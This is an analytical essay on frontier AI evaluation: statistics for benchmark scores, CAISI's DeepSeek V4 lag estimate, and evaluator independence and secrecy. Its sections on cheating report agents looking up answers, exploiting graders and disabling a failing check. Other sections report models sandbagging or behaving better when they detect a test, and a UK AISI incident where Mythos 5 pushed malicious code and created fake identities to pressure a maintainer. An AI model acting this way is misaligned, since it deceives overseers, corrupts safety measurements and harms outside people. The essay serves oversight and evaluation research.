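CAISI combined its results using item response theory, the method that it and UK AISI later applied to Kimi K3. The chance that model i solves task j is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success. The chance is 73% if its ability is one unit higher and 27% if it is one unit lower. A program finds the values that best fit all the recorded successes and failures, which came from 35 models on 16 benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the similar method behind Epoch's index, which works with whole benchmarks instead of single tasks.

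CAISI reports ability on a stretched scale, where 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 has 1,260 points and V4 has 800, so the ratio of their odds is

3^((1,260 − 800)/200) = 3^2.3 ≈ 12.5

If V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5's odds of solving it are about 12.5 to 1, or a 93% chance. On a harder task that V4 solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 58% of the time. Each model's level has a margin of error of 28 points, so the gap between them is 460 ± 40 points if the errors are independent. Given that margin, the 93% could be anywhere from 91% to 94%.

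This ratio applies to a single task, and benchmark totals usually show a smaller one. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, for example, success rates of 32% and 71% correspond to odds of 0.47 and 2.45, a ratio of about 5. The ratio shrinks because most benchmarks include tasks that are too easy or too hard to separate two models. Suppose both models solve a third of the tasks, neither solves another third, and V4 succeeds 50% of the time on the rest while GPT-5.5 succeeds 93% of the time. V4 would score 50% overall and GPT-5.5 only 64%.

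The formula also assumes that one ability explains the results in every subject. Opus 4.6 has 999 points, so it should have about three times V4's odds of solving each task. But V4 scored higher on all three mathematics tests. The differences are only 1 to 5 points on tests of 30 to 58 problems, so they could be luck, or V4 may be better at mathematics than its overall level suggests.

### From points to months

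To calculate a lag in months, CAISI plots each model's level against its release date and fits a straight line through each country's leading models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) counts a model as leading if it beat every earlier model from its country. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines, or how long after a US model a Chinese model reaches the same level.

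By a rough calculation, the leading US models gained around 58 points a month over eight months, rising from about V4's level with GPT-5 to 1,260 points with GPT-5.5. At that rate, V4's 28-point margin of error equals only about half a month, so sampling error has little effect on the estimated lag. The same conversion puts Opus 4.6 about four and a half months behind GPT-5.5, although Anthropic released it only two months earlier. The lag measures distance from the leading model, and most American models also have one.

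The lag also depends on the subject. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was similar in overall capability to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, a lag of about six months. In cyber tests, it was similar to Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a lag of four months. A government that wants to know how long it has to fix its networks should use the cyber lag. Both lags are based on publicly released models, so they can't show how far ahead a developer's unreleased models are.

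### Objections to the DeepSeek evaluation

The main objection is that the eight-month figure depends heavily on tests that outsiders can't inspect. CAISI gives equal weight to its five subjects and to each benchmark within a subject. By that rule, the three tests where V4 did worst would make up half the weight of the nine in the table, though the exact share could differ because the full calculation also includes older benchmarks. Two of the three are non-public. CAISI built both PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, and V4's score on the latter is an estimate from a subset of the tasks.

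CAISI fixed its set of benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't drop those on which V4 did well. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, which makes it unlikely that CAISI ran a faulty copy of the model. V4 was also well behind on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation made.

Neither answer is complete. An evaluator can fix its list of tests in advance and still include ones it expects a particular model to fail. CAISI could easily remove most of that doubt by publishing the list before each evaluation. Reproducing the GPQA-Diamond score doesn't show that CAISI's agent software suited V4, because GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test. The software's suitability matters for PortBench and the cyber tasks.

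The cost comparison is weaker. CAISI excluded US models that cost much more per token than V4 or did significantly worse on public benchmarks, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 was cheaper on 5 of 7 benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. One model can't represent the American market. If V4's public scores exaggerate its ability, as CAISI argues, the filter may also have excluded cheaper US models that are just as capable on unseen work. Any such error would favour DeepSeek, so it is hard to read the cost result as bias towards American companies.

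CAISI's earlier evaluation, from September 2025, reached the opposite conclusion on cost. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, one US model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance on 13 benchmarks. The evaluation, which covered three DeepSeek models and four American ones, also tested security. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on US frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. With a common jailbreak, that model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

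Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the 2025 report showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The security results somewhat support that claim, at least for agents, but the capability results don't. A model that is eight months behind can still be safe for ordinary work.

### Leaked questions and harder questions

V4 scored well on public tests and poorly on hidden ones, which looks like contamination. OpenAI had already found contamination on SWE-bench Verified in every frontier model it tested. To limit the problem, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports top scores only on task sets that developers can't download, and NIST keeps AITE's data sequestered.

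The results for GPT-5.4 mini suggest that contamination may not be the main cause. V4 scores 74% on SWE-bench Verified and 44% on PortBench. GPT-5.4 mini's score falls by a similar amount, from 73% to 41%, while GPT-5.5's falls by only 3 points. Contamination would have to have affected V4 and GPT-5.4 mini about equally and GPT-5.5, OpenAI's larger model, hardly at all. It seems more likely that PortBench is harder and better separates strong models from weaker ones.

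Memorised answers would have inflated V4's public scores, whereas tests that are just too easy would leave the scores accurate but of little use for judging how it handles difficult work. An evaluator could distinguish the two explanations by testing V4 on new questions of the same kind and difficulty. Its score would fall if it had memorised the old answers and otherwise stay about the same.

### The same model under two harnesses

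In ARC-AGI-3, players work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports one model's results on the same hidden games with two harnesses. The standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to write. The "Provider Adapter" also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features OpenAI designed for the model.

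| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The effort setting alone changes the score by up to 45 points with the standard harness but makes almost no difference with the Provider Adapter. The best result also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best standard run, partly because the model didn't have to work out the same things again.

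The gap persisted in the next version. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). But it scored 70.3% on the standard harness, according to ARC Prize figures that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month.

ARC Prize considers both results valid because the standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with its developer's tools. The Provider Adapter result is more useful to a company that plans to use those tools. Comparing one model's result on the Provider Adapter with a rival's on the standard harness would be badly misleading, so ARC Prize now publishes both with labels.

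Small changes in how a model is tested can also affect its score. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used the developer's prompt, which asked for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. Without that prompt, scores were 5–10% lower, a difference at least as large as any of the gaps between V4 and Opus 4.6 in mathematics. CAISI also warns that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, agent software and token limits.

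CAISI tested V4 with the same simple agent and token limits as the other models. This makes the comparison consistent, but it doesn't guarantee that every model performed at its best. A developer that trained its model to work with a particular harness could fairly argue that a common one puts it at a disadvantage. Reporting a second result with the developer's preferred harness, as ARC Prize does, would show whether this was true.

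### Agents that cheat on the task

An agent with a command line and internet access can sometimes pass a test without doing the task. In late 2025, NIST published a CAISI study of this behaviour, based on logs from its own evaluations. A language model searched the logs for suspicious runs, and people checked the cases of successful cheating.

Some agents looked up the answers. Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, uses problems from past competitions, and many contestants have posted their solutions online. CAISI found that GPT-5 succeeded by finding a solution on the internet in three cases, and o3 did so in one. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice downloaded a newer version of the software and read how someone had fixed the bug. Agents can do this even if the questions were never in the model's training data, so hiding a benchmark until after a model's release doesn't prevent it.

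Other agents exploited the grading. On CVE-Bench, a model must attack a server through a specific security flaw, and the grader checks whether the attack had the intended effect. In one task, GPT-4o was supposed to crash the server with a specially designed request. It instead sent an endless stream of random data until the server stopped responding, and the grader counted that as a success. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini passed five tasks with changes that satisfied the tests but would clearly fail as real fixes. In one case, it disabled the check that was reporting the bug.

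False successes raise a score more when a test has fewer tasks. Five false successes among SWE-bench Verified's 498 tasks add 1 percentage point. Three among Cybench's 40 would add 7.5 points if the model had one run per task. CAISI found that successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its benchmarks, but attempts were much more common. Every model in its Cybench analysis tried to guess at least one answer, and none of the guesses was correct.

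More recent models still try to cheat on evaluations. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports attempts by every model in its study, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The rate didn't clearly rise or fall with capability. In one case, AISI had accidentally set an impossible task, and the model wrote code on an outside internet service and used it to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

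Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated is unreliable. Models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. AISI therefore reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and to its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated them. An evaluator can never be sure of that, but a score deserves much more trust if someone has read the transcripts. NIST recommends using AI tools for part of this work, because reading every long transcript is too slow and spot checks can miss rare behaviour.

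Even when cheating ruins one measurement, an evaluator can use others. METR could not get a robust time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. METR still judged, from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI, that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research. That conclusion is less precise than a time horizon and relies partly on the developer's data, but it doesn't depend on how METR counted the cheating.

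### Models that recognise a test

Cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, while evaluation awareness can make it look less dangerous. According to O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness*, a model that recognizes it is being tested may deliberately do badly on a capability test, which researchers call sandbagging, or act more cooperatively than it would in normal use.

Evaluation awareness has become much more common. Hobbhahn's November 2025 talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, gave rates of 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. A year later, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

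A model can suspect a test and still behave normally, so these rates alone don't prove that the results are wrong. Experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested provide stronger evidence. Hobbhahn reported that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed this awareness and decreased when they added it. In those experiments, at least, the models behaved better because they thought they were being tested.

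The resulting error can be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of runs when it suspects nothing and in 1% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of evaluation runs, the evaluator will see misbehaviour in

0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 10% ≈ 1.4%

of them. If it suspects a test in only 10% of real use, the true rate there is

0.10 × 1% + 0.90 × 10% = 9.1%

The evaluation would understate the problem more than sixfold. The evaluator could count only the runs in which the model suspected nothing, but there would be about 40 of these in 1,000. Four cases of misbehaviour in 40 runs would give a Wilson interval from 4% to 23%. Those runs might also be unusual in some way that explains why the model suspected nothing.

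Apollo Research (2026) expects models' awareness of being tested to become harder to detect, because more capable models will probably be better at concealing it. More realistic tests and comparisons with records of actual use should help. For now, a low rate of bad behaviour in a test is weak evidence that a model is well behaved. A high rate is still a good reason for concern, because a model that misbehaves when it suspects it is being watched is unlikely to behave better when it doesn't.

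Sandbagging is less of a concern for capability scores like V4's, since developers mostly train models to do well on such tasks. It would be a more serious concern for a test that could block a model's release.

### Which errors more runs can fix

The earlier distinction between accuracy on a fixed benchmark and accuracy on similar tasks in general matters for how evaluators spend their money. NIST AI 800-3, the agency's report on statistics for AI evaluation, separates two sources of variation: questions differ in difficulty, and a model may answer the same question differently each time. A simplified formula for the standard error of a score on similar tasks in general is

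√((B + W/k)/n)

Here n is the number of questions, k is the number of runs on each, B is the variance between questions and W is the variance between runs. For an 80% score, B + W = 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. With 200 questions and one run each, the margin of error is ±5.5 points.

Suppose most of the variation is between questions (B = 0.12) rather than between runs of the same question (W = 0.04). Running every question five times then reduces the margin only to ±5.0 points. If the figures are reversed, five runs reduce it to ±3.5. Repeated runs therefore help more when a model's answers are erratic. If its answers are consistent, the evaluator should spend money on new questions instead.

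Tasks in real benchmarks can have similar average scores but differ in how much results vary between runs and between questions. NIST tested 22 models on three benchmarks and compared two tasks on which a group of the models averaged about 83%. One task consisted of word problems about simple tables, and the other asked whether logical arguments were valid. Results on each table question were more consistent from run to run than results on each logic question, but performance varied more from one table question to another.

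NIST also recommends a more complex statistical method, which estimates the difficulty of each question and often gives narrower intervals. It requires more assumptions about the data, some of which evaluators can check.

The statistics support V4's large gaps much better than its small ones. CAISI's July report gives an error of 5.4 points for V4 on PortBench. If that is one standard error, as in the report's charts, V4 trails GPT-5.5 by 34 ± 12 points. It trails Opus 4.6 by 16 ± 13 points, assuming that Opus 4.6 has about the same error as Opus 4.8. So even on one of V4's worst benchmarks, the range for its gap to Opus 4.6, the model DeepSeek compared it to, only just excludes zero.

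### Whether the test matches its name

Even a precise, honestly obtained score on hidden questions can measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles on language model benchmarks from leading conferences to see how they addressed construct validity. It warns that when a benchmark's tasks are only weakly linked to the ability it is supposed to measure, the results can lead to poorly supported scientific claims and misguided policy. It also offers a checklist for benchmark designers.

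Researchers can partly check validity with data. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two criteria from psychology. Convergent validity means that tests of the same ability give similar results, and discriminant validity means that tests of different abilities give different results. If a coding test and a mathematics test always ranked models identically, researchers would have little reason to think they measured separate skills. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both criteria to examine 56 benchmarks.

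CAISI's results allow a small version of this check. All three mathematics tests rank the four models in nearly the same order, with V4 ahead of Opus 4.6. SWE-bench Verified and PortBench share a different order, with Opus 4.6 ahead. This fits the idea that mathematics and software are separate abilities. However, CTF-Archive-Diamond gives nearly the same order as the software tests, although it is a cybersecurity test. It may measure the ability to work through a long task with tools as much as knowledge of hacking. Four models are far too few to settle this, but the same check on CAISI's 35 models would be informative.

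In Epoch's comparison of 17 benchmarks, scores correlated almost as well across categories as within them, so the categories add only a little information beyond a model's general ability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* analysed 192 models' results on more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks, and could predict a model's performance from 1–3% of the questions. Testing could therefore cost less, but thousands of questions may also contain much less separate information than their number suggests.

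Difficulty for people is also a poor guide to difficulty for models. On GPQA-Diamond, NIST found only a weak relationship between the difficulty the authors had assigned to a question and how hard it was for the 22 models. A model that passes a difficult exam may be unable to do the easier work that the exam assumes, which a person who passed could usually do. Employers and regulators therefore can't interpret a model's score as they would a person's.

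### What a score can support

Scores are good evidence for some claims. If a model completes a simulated attack and someone has checked the transcript, the evaluator has shown that the model can do that task under those conditions. Contamination and cheating are the main threats to this claim, and new tasks and careful review can address both. Large gaps between models are also fairly reliable if the evaluator ran the models in the same harness on hidden tasks. Trends over several years are more reliable than individual scores if the evaluator keeps the method constant.

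Claims that a model can't do something are much weaker, because a better harness might change the result completely, as it did for GPT-6 Astra. Claims that a model won't do something are also much weaker, because the model may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. Developers most want to rely on these two kinds of claims when they argue that a release is safe. People also usually treat exact ranks among the leading models, and lags stated to the month, with too little caution.

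CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag is sound as a broad finding. V4 was clearly behind GPT-5.5 on several kinds of difficult work in spring 2026, and DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks hid this. But another equally defensible set of tests could have given a noticeably shorter or longer lag. A government could reasonably use the result to expect a Chinese model with GPT-5.5's abilities within a year or so, but it shouldn't base an export rule on whether the lag is six months or eight.

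Evaluators mostly lack evidence that scores predict results outside the test. Princeton University cites a growing number of field reports of a gap between how agents perform on benchmarks and how they perform in use. NIST has pointed to a growing need to monitor AI systems after release. Its ARIA programme adds field tests with human users to model tests and red-teaming, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*.

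A direct study could be fairly simple. Researchers would first record the scores of several models. A group of companies would then assign incoming software jobs to the models at random. Engineers who didn't know which model had done the work would judge each result and check it again three months later for hidden faults. If Opus 4.6 has three times V4's odds of success, it should succeed about 75% of the time on jobs that V4 completes half the time. About 60 such jobs for each model would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

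The harder part is including enough models. If a study of 10 models found a correlation of 0.8 between test scores and real results, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.3 to 0.95, so the scores could be a weak guide to real results or an excellent one. With 40 models, the interval would be about 0.65 to 0.9. Few companies would want to give real work to 40 models, some of them poor, so several companies would probably have to pool their results.

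Nobody can run a study like this for biological weapons, and waiting for real attacks would defeat the purpose of testing. Researchers need safer substitutes that are closer to reality than a benchmark, such as the trial in which novices did no better in a laboratory with a language model's help. For cyberattacks, companies could let models attack copies of their networks, with their usual defenders on duty, and compare the results with the models' scores on cyber ranges.

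## Whether evaluators are independent, well run and open about results

Outsiders can rarely repeat a test of an unreleased model, so they have to trust whoever ran it. Supporters of government testing argue that private evaluators depend on developers for money or access, while supporters of private evaluators reply that a government can silence its own testers, and recent events support both complaints.

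### Money and ties to developers

Taxpayers fund the government institutes, so a developer can't threaten their budgets, but it can withhold its models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that UK AISI relies on developers' goodwill for access. An institute may worry that if it publishes a harsh report, the developer will delay access to its next model. This pressure is hard to detect because the developer wouldn't need to make a threat.

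The US center also has two roles that can conflict. It looks for faults in companies' models. According to NIST, the commerce secretary also made it the industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI, so it looks after the government's relationship with the companies whose models it tests.

Among the non-profits, METR takes no payment from developers for its assessments, but it has accepted free access and computing credits. These can be worth a lot, since ARC Prize's best run of GPT-6 Astra on a single benchmark cost about $19,000 and an evaluator may need many runs.

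Commercial evaluators often have closer ties to developers. Arena sells evaluations to developers whose models it ranks. Scale AI, which built the DualChem chemistry test with CAISSI, sold a 49% non-voting stake to Meta in 2025 for about $14 billion. A reader comparing Meta's models with a rival's would want to know about these ties, though neither proves that a score is wrong.

People also move between developers and evaluators. Paul Christiano, who heads AI safety at the US center, used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI. It is more practical to limit which decisions former employees of developers may take part in than to ban hiring them.

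#### The FrontierMath dispute

The best-known dispute about an evaluator's funding concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard, original mathematics problems that Epoch AI released in November 2024. Epoch kept almost all of the problems private to prevent contamination. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, whereas earlier models had solved less than 2%. Around the same time, Epoch updated its paper to acknowledge support from OpenAI, which had funded the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known this.

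Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch admitted in January 2025 that Epoch should have been more open with the mathematicians who contributed to FrontierMath. Its contract had prevented it from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, but access to them was still an advantage, because a developer can use private problems to choose between versions of a model or to decide which benchmark to feature at a launch.

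Epoch then published the terms of the arrangement and set aside about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. It also ran its own test of the public version of o3, which scored about 10%. The lower score doesn't prove that OpenAI's figure was false, because OpenAI had used an earlier version of o3 with more computing power, and the set of problems had changed.

The 50 held-out problems are a useful check, but only for large effects. Suppose a model has a true success rate of 25%, and Epoch compares its scores on 250 shared problems and the 50 held-out ones. The difference between the scores would have a margin of error of about 13 points, so Epoch probably wouldn't notice if access to the solutions had raised the score on the shared problems by 5 points.

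The secrecy clause did more damage than the payment. If Epoch had named OpenAI as the funder in November, mathematicians could have declined to take part, and readers could have been more cautious about the December score.

### Political control and capacity

Politicians can interfere with an evaluator even if it is independent of developers. In April 2026, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as head of CAISI after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* links the removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. In May, the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and gave no explanation.

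People can reasonably object to putting a company's recent employee in charge of testing that company and its rivals, but the government could have barred Burns from decisions about Anthropic, as public bodies often do in such cases. Any later director has good reason to think the job depends on what the White House thinks of their former employer.

CAISI is also small. It has about $15 million for 2026, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. Transformer reports that UK AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that a second-level audit of one developer would cost $1 million or more, so CAISI could pay for at most 15 if it did nothing else.

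The difference in resources may already affect what the two institutes find. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI discovered and none from CAISI. This is fairly weak evidence, because CAISI may have reported its findings privately, and developers choose what to publish.

Congress has considered several remedies. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that House budget rules allow. The draft Great American AI Act would authorize $100 million. Some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI out of the Commerce Department because the department's main purpose is to promote economic growth. A legal mandate would make CAISI harder to abolish, but it wouldn't by itself stop a president from replacing the director.

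The EU AI Office has a much firmer legal position, but its 40 or so safety staff have to supervise every developer that offers a model with systemic risk in the EU.

UK AISI has more staff and money than the US center, but its access to new models depends on decisions made abroad. In September 2026, the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from it until US agencies had finished their own reviews, according to a Politico report that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite. Access resumed after 17 days. METR's whole period of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 was shorter than that, so such a delay could easily use up all the time before a release.

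### The order to stop publishing

In June 2026, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer. Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter to the national cyber director and the head of the White House science office.

Budd argued that open findings help other researchers. He added that businesses could use CAISI's work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models, for example, to avoid unsafe products. He supported the NSA's role in testing and accepted that some results might have to stay secret, but asked the officials to allow publication "to the extent possible".

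The order can't have been a lasting ban on all assessments, because NIST lists reports on three Chinese models from after June: GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which came out on 14 August. The Kimi K3 assessment also included scores for leading US models for comparison. Officials may have limited the order to American models from the start, exempted Chinese ones later, or relaxed it within weeks.

The practical loss may therefore have been smaller than it first seemed. NIST's list includes a joint test with the UK from late 2024, but no separate report on an American model between then and June 2026. Even before the order, the center published mostly on Chinese models.

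Even so, publishing reports on only one country's models makes the center less credible. A company that reads its reports can learn about the weaknesses of DeepSeek's models but not those of the American models it is more likely to use. Foreign readers can also dismiss an accurate report as propaganda if the center never publishes an equally critical one on an American product.

### A testing framework that the public can't read

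Executive Order 14409 also called for a voluntary framework for testing the strongest models. According to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, the White House finished the framework by the 1 August deadline but refused to disclose its contents or who had seen it.

On 4 August, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies met officials in Washington to review the current draft of the White House's framework for evaluating AI models. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

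The non-profit Protect Democracy sued federal agencies to obtain the records. The government released 132 pages in September, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found very little in them about the framework itself. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides had reached an agreement that month, but the administration later declined to produce key documents.

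Secrecy also affects competition. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A company that attended the August meeting can plan its release around the review, while a small developer that didn't attend may not know whether the government would want to examine its model or what evidence it would ask for.

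### How much evaluators should publish

The case for secrecy is strongest for details that would help attackers. A full report on a cyber test could reveal which model is best at a particular attack and how the testers got around its safeguards. Published questions could also end up in models' training data, which would contaminate later tests. Developers might share less with an evaluator if they expected it to publish everything.

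These are good reasons to withhold test questions, transcripts and unfixed weaknesses, but not to hide who decides whether a model needs a review, how long the review can take, or how a developer can challenge the result. Tax authorities publish their audit rules but keep secret why they select a particular return, and a testing framework could work the same way.

Publishing scores and methods lets other people find mistakes. Critics could question CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek V4 was eight months behind only because CAISI had published both. Openness is especially important for CAISI because it also has to promote American AI, and readers can't otherwise tell whether that duty influenced its choice of tests. Other evaluators can also reuse a published method, which helps small institutes that can't afford to develop their own.

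An evaluator can compromise by publishing a summary, as UK AISI and CAISI did when they reported how far Kimi K3 got in a simulated attack without explaining how to carry one out. It can also wait until a developer has fixed a weakness before describing it.

An evaluator could also commit to a secret test by publishing a hash of the file containing the questions and scoring rules before testing a model. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file would almost certainly produce a different code. If the evaluator later showed the file to an auditor, the auditor could check it against the hash to confirm that nobody had changed the test after seeing the results. This check wouldn't show whether the questions were good.

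#### Testing without sharing secrets

An evaluator may want to keep its test questions confidential, and a developer may want the same for its model. In March 2026, CAISI agreed to work on this problem with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. NIST's *Announcement* (2026) describes research on testing AI systems while the data, models or benchmarks stay confidential.

One method uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer's hardware that even the machine's owner can't normally look inside. OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK institute worked together on Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. A test of this kind usually has four steps:

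1. Both sides inspect the program that will run the test and approve it.
2. The hardware produces a signed record of the program it has loaded, so they can check that it is the one they approved.
3. The developer sends the model and the evaluator sends the questions, both encrypted.
4. The program runs the test inside the enclave and releases only the results that both sides agreed to release.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a trial in which neither side had to reveal its secrets to the other. The approach suits question-and-answer tests better than long agent tasks, which may need outside tools and internet access. The two sides also have to agree on what information leaves the secure enclave where the test runs. If they release only a score, the evaluator can't read the transcripts to check for cheating or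 faulty grading.

Privacy software would probably have made little difference to the June order or the unpublished framework, because officials chose to withhold documents they already had. It is more useful for persuading a reluctant developer to allow a test.

### When a test affects real people

Even an honest, well-funded evaluator can run a dangerous test. On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its testing systems. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had been comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent had acted against real people or organisations on the internet.

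The institute counted 19 such actions. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, in 1 of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Mythos 5 acted beyond its task in 21% of runs (95% Wilson interval 11% to 35%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 3% (0.5% to 15%). Both intervals are too narrow because they are calculated as if the runs were independent, but later agents found and reused accounts and files that an earlier agent had left behind. That agent had also left public messages offering to collaborate.

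#### What went wrong

UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. Evaluators commonly did this to measure a model's full ability. UK AISI accepted that these choices had partly enabled the behaviour, and that it had not reconsidered the risk quickly enough as models improved. It had not told the agents to avoid acting against outsiders.

Some runs also had a faulty prompt, which led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its limits. The prompt can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in runs with the right instructions.

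The institute stopped the runs within an hour of the alert. But the behaviour had begun on 25 July, so some of it went unnoticed for up to three days. The institute had no system for watching this evaluation as it ran, and general security monitoring caught the behaviour.

UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that the institute had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, and could resume most of its work.

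#### Two investigations and an outside review

UK AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations on 23 October. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, but its grounds for thinking so were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other developers' models, though less often.

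Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they are more likely to detect that they are being tested.

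Both investigators, UK AISI and Anthropic, had reputations to protect. UK AISI could have blamed the model and Anthropic the test, but each published findings that embarrassed it, which makes their accounts more believable. Outside review would still help, especially because some commentators suspected a publicity stunt, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

UK AISI said in August that it intended to have METR carry out an independent review. METR is well qualified, but it uses UK AISI's Inspect software and has had a team working in Anthropic's offices. The field is so small that even a good outside reviewer may have ties to both evaluators and AI developers.

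Private evaluators have had similar failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The partner told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. One case from January came to light only in August, after a first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed it. UK AISI detected its own incident much sooner.

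#### Rules for the next incident

In October 2026, the US government published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test powerful agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's rules or security measures. The rules can be implicit, so the July case would count even though UK AISI hadn't explicitly forbidden the behaviour. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident but didn't.

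Several of the recommendations address weaknesses that the July test exposed:

- Give agents clear written limits on their task.
- Allow network access only to approved addresses where possible, through a gateway that staff monitor.
- Use fresh infrastructure for each run and restrict communication between agents.
- Build a way to stop an agent quickly, and practise using it.

An agent that can reach only approved addresses can't do everything a real attacker could, so the test may underestimate its abilities. Evaluators can restore some realism by copying parts of the internet into the test environment, but this takes time and money, and a model may detect that the copy is incomplete.

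Responsibility for such incidents also needs to be clearer. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists future work on coordination between developers, deployers and users, but doesn't mention evaluators. In the July incident, the evaluator chose the task, switched off the safeguards and provided the internet connection, while the developer had trained the model.

### Published rules, repeat tests and accreditation

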